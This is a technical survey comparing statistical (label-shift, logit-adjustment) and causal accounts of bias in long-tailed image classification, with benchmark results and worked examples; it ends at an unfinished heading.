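# Causal and statistical accounts of bias in long-tailed image classification

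## Long-tailed image data and the terms used to describe its bias

Long-tailed image classification means training an image classifier on data in which a few classes have many images and most have few. Photo collections tend to be long-tailed because people photograph common things more often than rare ones. A classifier trained on such data usually does well on the common classes (the head) and badly on the rare ones (the tail). Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about why. In one account, which is statistical, the cause is a difference between the class frequencies in the training images and those that matter when the classifier is in use. In another, which uses causal graphs, the cause is a hidden variable that influences both the image's features and the prediction. The two accounts sometimes lead to nearly the same correction, so accuracy figures alone often cannot show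 which is right.

### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, ImageNet-LT. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*. They removed images from ImageNet-2012, a roughly balanced collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, until the class sizes followed a Pareto distribution, a power law with a long tail. ImageNet-LT has 115,846 training images in 1,000 classes. The largest class has 1,280 images and the smallest has 5, so the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, is 256. The test set is balanced, with 50 images per class.

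Liu and colleagues also reported accuracy separately for many-shot classes (over 100 training images), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (under 20), and most later work does the same. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) reports that 391 many-shot classes contain 89,293 of the ImageNet-LT images, or 77%. The 136 few-shot classes contain 1,643 images in total, about 12 each.

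Three other benchmarks come up often:

- CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT are cut-down versions of two sets of tiny images, with 10 and 100 classes, which researchers thin to a chosen imbalance ratio, usually 10, 50 or 100.
- Places-LT has 62,500 training images of 365 kinds of scene, from 5 to 4,980 per class, a ratio of 996.
- iNaturalist 2018 has 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species, from 2 to 1,000 per class, and its imbalance comes from what people actually photographed.

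The imbalance ratio measures how uneven a dataset's class sizes are, but not how few images the rare classes have. At a ratio of 100, the smallest class has 50 images in CIFAR-10-LT and 5 in CIFAR-100-LT.

Because these test sets are balanced, the ordinary error rate on them equals the balanced error, which is the average of the per-class error rates. A mistake on a class with 5 training images therefore counts as much as a mistake on a class with 1,280.

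### How a standard classifier fails

A deep image classifier has two parts. The backbone, for instance ResNet-50 (a convolutional network with 50 layers), turns an image x into a list of about two thousand numbers, its features h(x). The last layer is a linear classifier. It keeps a weight vector w_y and an offset b_y for each class y, and computes a score for that class, the logit:

f_y(x) = w_y · h(x) + b_y

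The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(y | x) = exp f_y(x) / Σ_c exp f_c(x)

The network predicts the class with the largest logit. Training adjusts both parts of the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x) for the true class y, averaged over the training images. Class frequency affects the loss because each image adds one term to this average. In ImageNet-LT, one class contributes 1,280 terms and another contributes 5.

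Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, trained a ResNet-50 with the standard softmax on ImageNet-LT for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and measured recall, the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly. Test recall was 66.03% for many-shot classes, 38.13% for medium-shot classes and 8.76% for few-shot classes, and averaged 44.88% over all classes. In a typical few-shot class, the network labelled four or five of the fifty test images correctly. These figures come from a single run, but repeated runs of their other methods differed by about one percentage point or less, so noise cannot explain a gap this large.

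The network misclassified most of the few-shot training images as well, even after training on them in every epoch. Zhu and colleagues report that test recall on these classes was nearly half of training recall.

They also work out how the lean towards the head can begin. Each image of class y pulls w_y towards its own features. Each image of any other class pushes w_y away, in proportion to the probability that the network mistakenly assigns to y. Suppose that at the start all classes have equal probability and all images have identical features. The net push on w_y is then proportional to

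C · n_y − N

where C is the number of classes, n_y the image count of class y and N the total number of images. On ImageNet-LT this is positive only for classes with more than about 116 images. The biggest class starts with a strong push upwards, and a five-image class starts with a push down. The calculation covers an idealised first step, and Zhu and colleagues do not offer it as a description of the whole course of training.

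### Rebalancing, and a puzzle about where it helps

The obvious remedy is to make the classes count equally during training. Re-weighting multiplies each image's loss by a weight that is larger for rarer classes. In the simplest version, the weight is the inverse of the class's image count. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) replaces the raw count with an "effective number" that accounts for overlap between images of the same class. Re-sampling keeps the loss unchanged but changes which images the network trains on. It picks a class uniformly at random, then picks an image from that class with replacement.

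Averaged over many draws, re-sampling and inverse-count re-weighting optimise the same objective. But re-sampling repeats images from small classes and leaves out many from large ones. On ImageNet-LT, 115,846 balanced draws would show the network each image of a five-image class about 23 times, so it can memorise them. The same draws would include at most one in eleven of the 1,280 images in the largest class, so the network will underuse that class's data.

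Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *BBN*, tested how rebalancing affects the backbone and the classifier separately. They trained a backbone by plain cross-entropy, re-weighting or re-sampling, and froze it. They then trained a new linear classifier on the frozen features in each of the same three ways, which gave nine combinations. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50, rebalancing always lowered the error when applied to the classifier and raised it when applied to the backbone. The best combination was a backbone trained by plain cross-entropy with a classifier trained by re-sampling.

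In a separate comparison of feature quality on the same data, Zhou and colleagues found an error of 58.62% with features from plain training, 63.17% with re-weighting and 63.71% with re-sampling. These figures are useful only for ranking the features. An ordinary network that learned its features and classifier together had an error of 56.15%. The pattern from the nine combinations also held when they transferred the CIFAR-100-LT features to CIFAR-10-LT, and on the 2017 and 2018 iNaturalist data.

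Kang and colleagues, in work published in 2020, had turned the same observation into a recipe. Train the whole network on the data as they come, freeze the backbone, then retrain only the linear classifier with class-balanced sampling. The second step goes by the name of classifier re-training, or cRT. Zhu and colleagues reran it in 2026 beside the plain softmax, with these test recalls in per cent:

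| Dataset | Training | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Plain softmax | 66.03 | 38.13 | 8.76 | 44.88 |
| ImageNet-LT | cRT | 61.86 | 45.89 | 26.97 | 49.46 |
| Places-LT | Plain softmax | 38.52 | 18.28 | 3.51 | 22.67 |
| Places-LT | cRT | 37.32 | 25.76 | 14.41 | 27.70 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Plain softmax | 75.26 | 66.24 | 60.03 | 64.71 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | cRT | 72.88 | 69.05 | 66.24 | 68.34 |

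On ImageNet-LT, few-shot recall triples while the many-shot classes lose about four points, and the backbone is no better than before. The 479 medium-shot classes in Zhu and colleagues' split contribute more to the overall gain than the few-shot classes do, about 3.7 points against 2.5. iNaturalist's imbalance ratio is about twice that of ImageNet-LT, yet the plain softmax already recalls 60% of its few-shot images, so the ratio alone is not a reliable guide to few-shot recall.

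*Rectifying Soft-Label Entangled Bias in Long-Tailed Dataset Distillation* (2025) draws the usual conclusion from two-stage training, that a backbone trained on long-tailed data keeps sufficient capacity to extract information about tail classes. "Sufficient" is too strong a word for a recall of 27%. It is safer to conclude that the plain backbone contains a good deal of information about rare classes that the plain linear classifier does not use.

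Two-stage training has also lost some of its advantage since 2020. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Balanced Softmax, a loss that adds the logarithm of each class's training frequency to its logit during training. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, overall accuracy was 37.33% for plain training, 39.57% for cRT, the original two-stage recipe, and 40.73% for single-stage Balanced Softmax. Retraining the classifier after Balanced Softmax raised overall accuracy only to 41.07%, although few-shot accuracy rose from 19.91% to 25.06%. On ImageNet-LT, retraining raised few-shot accuracy by 6.92 points but lowered overall accuracy. The two-stage recipe therefore beats plain training and crude rebalancing, but a well-chosen loss can beat the original recipe in one stage.

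The asymmetry that Zhou and colleagues found still needs explaining. In *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad*, Tang, Huang and Zhang (2020) ask, "why is the re-balanced classifier good but the re-balanced feature learning bad?" If unequal class sizes only harmed the parts of the model they affected, equalising them should help the backbone as well as the classifier.

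The statistical account attributes the bias to label shift, in which class frequencies differ between training and test data but the distribution of images within each class stays the same. If so, correcting the class scores should remove much of the bias. Tang and colleagues instead attribute the bias to the optimiser's momentum, a running average of past gradients, which they treat as a common cause of the features and the predictions.

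### The causal vocabulary

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and the arrows never form a loop. Two positions that a variable can have in such a graph matter here, and Tang and colleagues give an everyday example of each.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even where neither affects the other. For example, older people exercise more once they retire and also get cancer more often, so age produces a correlation between exercise and cancer. A careless reader of the data might conclude that exercise is dangerous. A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. Taking a drug can help a patient through the placebo effect as well as through the drug's chemistry, which makes the placebo effect a mediator between drug and cure. Adjusting for a confounder removes a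 distortion, whereas removing a mediator also removes part of a real effect, which may or may not be desirable.

The do-operator distinguishes setting a value from observing it. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where x occurs, whereas P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if an intervention makes x occur in every case. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. A low reading is good evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing its needle to zero does not change the pressure. In a causal graph, do(x) deletes every arrow that points into x and keeps the others.

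Nobody can rerun the world with x set by hand for every photograph, so P(y | do(x)) usually has to come from observed data. Backdoor adjustment is one way to get it. If z is the only confounder of x and y, the observed and the adjusted probabilities are

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formulas differ only in the last factor. The first averages over the values of z that tend to accompany x, and the second averages over the values of z in the whole population.

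Take a classifier that has to decide whether a certain shape x is a cow. The background z is either grass or sand, and it influences both which shapes turn up and which label is likely. The shape appears on grass 90% of the time. Given the shape, the probability of a cow is 0.9 on grass and 0.5 on sand. The observed probability is

P(cow | x) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

Now suppose that grass and sand are equally common across all images. Backdoor adjustment gives

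P(cow | do(x)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Both lines use the same shape and the same probabilities on each background. The observed figure is 0.16 higher because grass is more common behind this shape than across all images. If grass were the background in 90% of all images, regardless of shape, the adjusted figure would also be 0.86 and there would be no confounding to remove.

The choice between 0.86 and 0.70 depends on where the classifier will be used. If the shape will still appear on grass nine times in ten, 0.86 is the better forecast. The adjusted figure, 0.70, suits a setting where background and shape are no longer associated. The graph does not determine which setting applies, so it would be a mistake to call 0.70 the true probability and 0.86 the biased one.

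The adjustment also requires z to be known and measured, and the graph to be correct. Kaddour and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind causal methods often cannot be tested with the available data. They add that confounding is most harmful when the confounder is hidden, because a model will then exploit the spurious association as long as doing so improves training performance. They give an ImageNet example similar to that of the cow, in which animals' surroundings act as a hidden confounder. Photographs of birds tend to include trees and branches, and classifiers are more likely to misclassify the same object against a different background.

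### Three problems that share the name "bias"

Papers on long-tailed data use "bias" for at least three things, and a cure for one can leave the others untouched.

One problem is that the training data represent the wrong target population. If every class in ImageNet-LT had a thousand times as many images, the imbalance ratio would still be 256, but the smallest class would have 5,000 images, which is plenty to learn from. A plain softmax classifier would still favour the larger class when an image was ambiguous, and this would be correct if future images arrived in the same proportions. It is wrong only because the balanced test set gives every class the same weight. Since the training and test frequencies are both known, a calculation can correct the error without new images.

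A calculation of that kind does not add images to a class that has too few. Even a balanced dataset has too little data if every class has only five images, because five images show too little of how the members of a class vary. Zhu and colleagues measured a drop from training recall to test recall on the few-shot classes. This drop points to a shortage of data, and a mismatch in class frequencies would not cause it by itself.

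Reliance on a spurious cue is a separate problem from scarcity and a long tail. The full ImageNet training set has between 732 and 1,300 images in every class, so neither scarcity nor a long tail can explain why its classifiers use trees and boughs to recognise birds. Equalising the class sizes also does not help a classifier separate cows from grass if every cow in the collection stands on grass. In practice, the three problems occur together in the same classes. For example, a training set might contain 1,280 photographs of horses but only five of cows, all taken in meadows. The cow class then has all three problems, and low recall on cows does not show how much each one contributed.

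## Bias as a difference in class frequencies between training and test

On the statistical account, a classifier trained on long-tailed data is right about the wrong population. It has learned how probable each class is for images from the training population, but its users judge it as if every class were equally common. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, set out the argument for deep networks, and note that the correction it leads to is a classic one. It has three premises:

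1. The right measure of performance is the balanced error.
2. Within each class, training images and test images have the same distribution.
3. The network's output p(y | x) is a good estimate of the training posterior, meaning the probability that an image x from the training population belongs to class y.

If all three hold, a simple correction gives the lowest possible balanced error. It divides the network's probability for each class by that class's share of the training data and predicts the class with the largest result.

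### Deriving the correction from Bayes' rule

Let π_y be the class prior (the share of class y in the training population), C the number of classes, and ŷ(x) the class that a classifier picks for image x. The classifier's recall on class y is the total probability, under P(x | y), of the images that it labels y. Balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error, is the average of these recalls:

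balanced accuracy = (1/C) Σ_y Σ_{x: ŷ(x)=y} P(x | y) = (1/C) Σ_x P(x | ŷ(x))

The last step works because the classifier gives each image exactly one label, so each image contributes one term to the double sum. The best classifier makes every term as large as possible by picking the class with the highest P(x | y), the class under which the image is most likely.

Ordinary accuracy on the training population has an extra factor:

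ordinary accuracy = Σ_x π_ŷ(x) P(x | ŷ(x))

Here the best choice is the class with the highest π_y P(x | y), so a common class can be the best choice even when a rarer class matches the image better.

A classifier does not usually model P(x | y), which would mean modelling the distribution of photographs. Bayes' rule makes that unnecessary:

P(y | x) = π_y P(x | y) / P(x), and therefore P(y | x) / π_y = P(x | y) / P(x)

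P(x) is the same for every class, so ranking the classes by P(y | x) / π_y gives the same order as ranking them by P(x | y). The network estimates P(y | x), and the class counts give π_y. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction of log π_y from each logit, which is the basis of logit adjustment.

The rule "pick the highest P(x | y)" does not contain π_y. Menon and colleagues point out that the best classifier under balanced error is therefore the same however skewed the training population is.

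### A two-class example

Suppose a head class makes up 95% of the training population and a tail class 5%. A certain image has likelihood 0.2 under the head class and 0.6 under the tail class, so it looks three times more typical of the tail. The training posterior for the head class is

0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 0.19 / 0.22 = 86%

A perfect classifier for this population predicts the head class. If the two classes had equal priors, the posterior for the tail class would be 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 75%, and the classifier would predict the tail class instead.

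The natural logarithm of the odds (head against tail) separates the two influences:

ln(0.19 / 0.03) = ln(0.2 / 0.6) + ln(0.95 / 0.05)

1.85 = −1.10 + 2.94

The image contributes −1.10 to the log-odds, in favour of the tail class. The class frequencies add ln 19 = 2.94 for every image, in favour of the head class. Subtracting 2.94 from the total leaves only the image's contribution, which is odds of three to one for the tail class.

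The subtraction changes the prediction only for images that are between 1 and 19 times more likely under the tail class than under the head class. For the largest and smallest classes of ImageNet-LT, the offset is ln 256 ≈ 5.55, so the range is 1 to 256.

### Balanced error is a choice

Menon and colleagues reject the ordinary error rate because a trivial classifier can do well on it. In the example, always predicting the head class gives an error of 5% but a balanced error of 50%. This is a good reason to consider more than the ordinary error, but it does not establish that all classes should count equally.

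The choice is easier to see as a statement about costs. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, gives the standard two-class rule. If correct predictions cost nothing, predict the tail class when

P(x | tail) / P(x | head) > (cost of a false tail / cost of a missed tail) × (π_head / π_tail)

With the priors above, the threshold is 19 if both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a tail image is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1, the same as for balanced error. Using balanced error on this population therefore in effect treats a mistake on a tail image as 19 times as bad as a mistake on a head image.

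Sometimes that is about right, and sometimes it is too little. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, give the example of Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs in which most of the threatened species are in the tail. A botanist monitoring biodiversity may want those species to count for more than common weeds. Ding and colleagues let the user choose a weight ω(y) for each class, and show that the best rule then ranks classes by

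ω(y) · P(y | x) / π_y

They prove this for short lists of candidate labels, but the derivation above gives the same ranking for single labels when ω(y) replaces 1/C. Equal weights give the balanced rule, and weights equal to the class priors cancel the division and give the ordinary posterior.

In the second case, the correction does harm if all mistakes are equally bad. In the example, the corrected classifier would label all images like the one described as tail, although 86% of them would belong to the head class.

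Hong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, object to the uniform test set for this reason. They generalise the correction by subtracting the log of the training prior from each logit and adding the log of the test prior. To try it, they trained classifiers on ImageNet-LT and thinned the test set to various imbalance ratios, either in the same direction as the training data or in reverse, with the rare training classes most common. Overall accuracy in per cent was:

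| Test set | Plain softmax | Softmax corrected for the test prior | Balanced Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, ratio 50 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 62.5 |
| Same direction, ratio 5 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 57.0 |
| Uniform | 48.2 | 52.8 | 52.1 |
| Reversed, ratio 5 | 38.9 | 49.3 | 46.5 |
| Reversed, ratio 50 | 27.9 | 49.0 | 39.7 |

The first two columns come from the same trained network. Changing the offsets adds 21 points on the most strongly reversed test set and almost nothing on the set most like the training data. Balanced Softmax, which is designed for a uniform test set, beats the plain softmax by four points on that set and loses by four when the test data are heavily skewed towards the head. The statistical account predicts these results. There were only 50 test images per class, so the test ratio could not go above 50, compared with 256 in training.

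*Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhang, Hooi and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on more datasets. On ImageNet-LT, plain softmax led Balanced Softmax by 66.1% to 63.2% when the test set was skewed in the same direction as the training set at a ratio of 50, but trailed by 48.0% to 52.3% on uniform data. On iNaturalist 2018, Balanced Softmax led by 70.3% to 65.4% even when the test set favoured the head classes. The test ratio there was only 3, against 500 in training, and Balanced Softmax also led on ImageNet-LT at a ratio of 2. Test sets this mildly skewed are closer to uniform than to the training data.

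Balanced test sets are still the usual choice, and *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) uses one. They are a reasonable way to compare methods, as long as readers don't treat the score as a prediction of accuracy in deployment.

### Label shift is a causal assumption

The second premise is the core of label shift. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) lists "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. The usual justification for the premise is causal.

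*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between predicting an effect from its cause (causal prediction) and predicting a cause from its effect (anticausal prediction). Its example of anticausal prediction is reading handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and this intention produces a hand movement that produces the image. The class causes the image, so the arrow in the causal graph runs from the class y to the image x, while the classifier predicts y from x.

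They then assume that the mechanism that turns causes into effects is independent of how often each cause occurs. For example, having more 7s in a stack of forms does not change how people write them. Under this assumption, a change in P(y) gives no reason to expect a change in P(x | y), so the new posterior follows from Bayes' rule with the old P(x | y) and the new P(y). *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* describes the same situation as an intervention that changes the class frequencies but not the process that generates the images.

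If x caused y instead, independence of cause and mechanism would keep P(y | x) fixed while P(x) changed, a situation called covariate shift. The training posterior would then still be correct and need no adjustment for the new population.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use a pneumonia detector as an example. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of X-rays, but in January it flags 5%. Diseases cause symptoms, so during an outbreak the X-rays of sick patients look the same as before, but a given cough or shadow is much stronger evidence of pneumonia. A detector that keeps the 0.1% prior will underestimate the probability of pneumonia in doubtful cases, so the true rate is probably above 5%.

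Under label shift, we can estimate the new rate of disease without any new diagnoses, because a classifier flags the same share of each class whenever P(x | y) is fixed. Suppose the detector flags 60% of the sick and 0.04% of the healthy, or 0.1% of the training population overall. If it flags 5% of the new population, that rate, q, satisfies 0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q) = 0.05, so q is about 8.3%. Lipton and colleagues solve the same kind of equation for many classes at once, using the classifier's confusion matrix.

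The estimator works less well with a thousand long-tailed classes. When Zhang and colleagues used it to adjust their own ensemble on ImageNet-LT, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 69.1% on test data skewed like the training data at a ratio of 50. But accuracy fell from 58.8% to 53.3% on uniform data and from 49.8% to 36.8% on data with the reverse skew. One likely reason is that the method needs a classifier that can tell the classes apart, which is what a long-tailed classifier does worst. So the general correction is most dependable when someone already knows the test frequencies.

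Lipton and colleagues call label shift a strong assumption that is reasonable in many practical situations. The assumption fails when something affects both the class frequencies and the appearance of the images. Zhang and colleagues motivate their work with a driving system trained in a city, where pedestrians are common and stones on the road are rare, and then used in the mountains, where the reverse is true. The class frequencies change, but so do the backgrounds, the light and probably the pedestrians' clothes. New offsets would correct only for the change in frequencies. A dataset may also over-represent some attributes within a class, such as one colour or pose.

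The statistical account therefore also has a causal graph, with an arrow from class to image. It differs from the explicitly causal accounts in which other variables the graph includes.

### Do tail classes look the same in training and test?

*Rethinking Class-Balanced Methods for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from a Domain Adaptation Perspective* (Jamal, Brown and colleagues, 2020) argues that the assumption that a class's training images resemble its test images fails for tail classes. Representative training photographs are easy to collect for dogs but hard to collect for the king eider, a sea duck with few images in iNaturalist, so the training images of king eiders will differ from those the classifier is later given.

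They start from the expected error on the test population and rewrite it as an average over the training population. Each training image then needs the weight

[P_test(y) / P_train(y)] × [P_test(x | y) / P_train(x | y)]

Class-balanced re-weighting uses the first factor and assumes the second equals one. Jamal and colleagues write the whole weight as w_y + ε, where w_y depends only on the class and ε corrects for the individual image. They compute w_y from the "effective number" of images in the class and learn ε from a small balanced development set.

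Training begins with plain cross-entropy. In the second stage, the procedure for each batch is:

1. Set every ε to zero and take a trial training step with the weights w_y.
2. Measure the loss of the resulting network on images from the development set.
3. Change each ε in the direction that would have lowered that loss.
4. Go back and take the real training step with the new weights.

The per-image weights helped on all their benchmarks. Test error in per cent was:

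| Dataset | Plain cross-entropy | Class weights only | Class and image weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 200 | 34.32 | 31.11 | 29.34 |
| ImageNet-LT | 74.74 | 73.41 | 70.10 |
| Places-LT | 73.00 | 71.14 | 69.20 |

With a larger network, ResNet-50, the ImageNet-LT errors were 59.0%, 58.2% and 52.0%. Classifier re-training, which uses no per-image weights, reached 52.7%.

These gains are real, but they are weak evidence against label shift. CIFAR-10-LT is CIFAR-10 with training images deleted at random. Random deletion changes the number of images in a class but not the distribution they come from, so label shift holds by construction, and the method still beat class weights there. Five random photographs of a class may represent it badly, even though they come from the same distribution as the rest. The problem Jamal and colleagues describe with the king eider is mostly a shortage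 of images, not a change in P(x | y).

Two further details suggest the learned weights do not measure a difference between distributions. The ratio P_test(x | y) / P_train(x | y) averages at most one over the training images of a class, so ε should average about zero or less in every class. In the averages Jamal and colleagues plot for CIFAR-10-LT, tail classes usually have larger values than head classes, as they would if ε were partly rebalancing the classes further.

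Their ablation supports the same conclusion, though less consistently. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, fixed class weights gave an error of 27.63%. Learning the class weights from the development set, with no per-image component, reduced it to 25.42%, and the full method reduced it to 23.59%. More than half of the gain therefore came from learning class weights alone, which is consistent with label shift. At a ratio of 20, however, learning the class weights barely reduced the error (from 15.64% to 15.62%), while the full method reduced it to 13.54%.

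The development set also provides extra information. For ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, it has ten images per class from the validation data, twice as many as the smallest class has for training. These images influence the weight of every training image, although the network does not train on them directly.

The assumption that P(x | y) is the same in training and test can still fail for photographs collected in the field. Suppose the training photographs of a rare duck all come from specialists with long lenses, but the test photographs come from people with phones after the duck turns up in a city park. P(x | y) then changes between training and test. The thinned benchmarks can't show this effect because they are built to keep P(x | y) the same.

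### How good the posterior has to be

The remaining premise is that the network estimates the training posterior well. There is a sound theoretical reason to expect this, because, as Alsulaimawi explains, cross-entropy and squared error belong to a family of losses whose expected value is lowest when the output matches the true posterior, whatever the architecture. Hong and colleagues also found that a real network's outputs reflected the training frequencies. When they averaged a CIFAR-100-LT classifier's predicted probabilities over a balanced test set, classes with more training images tended to have higher averages.

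But the correction requires the smallest probabilities to be very precise. Suppose only the largest and the smallest class of ImageNet-LT are plausible for an image. The corrected rule picks the smallest class as soon as the network gives it more than 1/257, or about 0.4%. Changing the network's output for that class from 0.2% to 0.6% therefore changes the corrected prediction but not the ordinary one, and the network has five images of that class from which to learn the difference. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities of neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so they let the strength of the correction vary.

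Zhu and colleagues go further and deny that the mismatch between training and test frequencies is the fundamental problem. They cite the high training error on rare classes and the drop from training to test recall, which they expect under any test distribution. The training error is a weak objection because the frequency account also predicts it. In the two-class example, a classifier with perfect posteriors would label the tail images as head even in the training set, so only the drop in recall counts against the frequency account.

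Zhu and colleagues' results with the correction itself are more informative. If the network's posteriors were exact, subtracting one times the log prior would be optimal. They varied this coefficient in the training loss, and on most of their datasets a value other than one gave higher average test recall. On the artificially thinned benchmarks, the other two premises hold because the test set is balanced and images were deleted at random, so the discrepancy probably comes from the network's estimates.

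## Corrections that follow from the class-frequency account

Menon and colleagues correct the logits by log π_y either after training or inside the training loss, and call both methods logit adjustment.

### Two places for the same offset

The post-hoc version does not touch training:

1. Train the network with ordinary cross-entropy on the long-tailed data.
2. Estimate π_y as the share of training images that belong to class y.
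3. For a new image, predict the class with the largest f_y(x) − τ log π_y.

In theory the strength τ is 1, but it can be tuned on held-out images to compensate for poorly calibrated probabilities. Dividing every adjusted score by τ doesn't change their order, so a correction of strength τ gives the same predictions as dividing the logits by τ (temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a network) and then applying the full correction.

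The other version changes the loss but not the prediction rule:

1. Add τ log π_c to the logit of every class c, and compute the cross-entropy from the sums: −log [ exp(f_y(x) + τ log π_y) / Σ_c exp(f_c(x) + τ log π_c) ]
2. Train the network with this loss.
3. For a new image, predict the class with the largest f_y(x), without any offset.

The offset has a plus sign here and a minus sign in the post-hoc version because, during training, the sum of each logit and its offset has to match the training population, in which head classes are common. The offset already accounts for how common each class is, so the network only has to learn the rest. With τ = 1 and a perfect fit, f_y(x) equals log P(x | y) plus a constant that is the same for every class, so choosing the class with the highest f_y(x) minimizes balanced error.

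Adding the offset τ log π_y to the logits during training is closely related to subtracting it after training. If g_y(x) = f_y(x) + τ log π_y, then g is an ordinary set of logits, and f is what remains after the post-hoc subtraction. When the training problem is convex, as when fitting only a linear classifier on fixed features, both versions should give the same predictions. A deep network can reach a different solution when the offset is present during training.

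In ImageNet-LT, the offset is largest between the class with 1,280 training images and the class with 5, and it is zero between classes of equal size. Suppose an image belongs to the smallest class and only the largest class competes with it. If the two scores are equal, the ordinary softmax gives the true class a probability of 1/2, and the loss is 0.69. The adjusted softmax with τ = 1 multiplies the competitor's term by 256, so the probability falls to 1/257 and the loss rises to 5.55. To bring the loss back to 0.69, the network has to raise the smallest class's score until it leads by ln 256 = 5.55. For an image of the largest class, the loss is 0.69 even when that class's score is 5.55 below the smallest class's.

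Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, reached the same loss independently. Their Balanced Softmax multiplies each exponential by the class's image count:

n_y exp f_y(x) / Σ_c n_c exp f_c(x)

Since n_y = N π_y, the total N cancels, leaving the logit-adjusted softmax with τ = 1. Their derivation also assumes label shift.

### Correcting twice

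Scores from a model trained with the adjusted loss no longer contain the class frequencies, so subtracting log π_y from them introduces a bias towards the tail.

In the earlier example, the head class has 95% of the training population, the tail class has 5%, and an image is ten times more typical of the head. A network trained with the adjusted loss favours the head class by 10 to 1. The second subtraction multiplies the odds of the tail class by 19, so the prediction now favours the tail by 19 to 10. This prediction is wrong for a balanced population, where the odds are 10 to 1 for the head, and further off for the training population, where they are 190 to 1.

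Class-balanced sampling can cause the same problem less visibly. If every batch contains equal numbers of images from each class, the network already learns from balanced data, so there is no imbalance left for the offset to correct. Ren and colleagues find that when the training loss is close to zero, combining balanced sampling with the offset weights classes by 1/n_y², instead of the 1/n_y used in inverse-frequency weighting.

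Their experiments only partly confirm that adding balanced sampling to Balanced Softmax is harmful. They retrained the classifier on a fixed backbone with and without balanced sampling. At an imbalance ratio of 200, balanced sampling lowered accuracy from 45.1% to 42.0% on CIFAR-100-LT but raised it from 78.6% to 80.6% on CIFAR-10-LT. Their remedy, the Meta Sampler, learns how often to draw each class by checking trial training steps against a class-balanced sample. It reached 45.5% on CIFAR-100-LT and 81.5% on CIFAR-10-LT, but they say it requires a lot of computation and is slow on large datasets.

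### Which losses aim at the balanced error

A loss is Fisher consistent for the balanced error if minimising it on unlimited data, with no restriction on the classifier, also minimises the balanced error. This is a minimal requirement, since a consistent loss can still do badly with five images per class.

Menon and colleagues study a family of losses with a weight α_y for each class and a margin Δ_yc for each pair of classes:

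α_y · log [ 1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(Δ_yc + f_c(x) − f_y(x)) ]

The margin Δ_yc is the extra lead that the true class y needs over the competitor c. Their theorem is that the loss is Fisher consistent if, for some positive numbers δ_y,

α_y = δ_y / π_y and Δ_yc = log(δ_c / δ_y)

Weighting images of class y by α_y has the same effect, on average, as changing the class's share from π_y to one proportional to π_y α_y, which equals δ_y. The margins then subtract log δ_y from the learned scores, leaving log P(x | y) plus a constant for any δ. The weights can therefore do part of the correction and the margins the rest, as long as together they correct for class frequency exactly once.

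Setting every δ_y to 1 gives inverse-frequency weighting with no margins, and setting δ_y = π_y gives logit adjustment with no weights. Intermediate choices of δ_y are also consistent, but combining full weights with full margins is not.

For two classes, Menon and colleagues also derive a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. A convenient way to read it is to ask how probable the rare class must be, in the training population, before a perfectly trained classifier predicts it. For balanced error, this switching point has to equal the rare class's prior. If that prior is 5%, their condition gives the following:

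| Loss | Switching point |
|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 50% |
| Adaptive margin, which depends only on the true class | 45% |
| Equalised margin, which depends only on the competitor | 8.9% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 5% |
| Logit-adjusted loss, τ = 1 | 5% |
| Inverse-frequency weights and logit-adjusted loss together | 0.3% |

Cao and colleagues' adaptive margin is larger when the true class is rare. Tan and colleagues' equalised loss reduces the penalty that rare classes receive as competitors. Both margins are one-sided, because they use the frequency of only one class in the pair. Making the adaptive margins larger does not help much, because the switching point stays above one third if all margins are positive and there are no weights.

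Inverse-frequency weighting follows from the class-frequency account but often does little for a deep network. Once the network fits every training image almost perfectly, the loss is close to zero whatever the class weights are, so they hardly affect which solution training reaches.

### Why rescaling the scores is different

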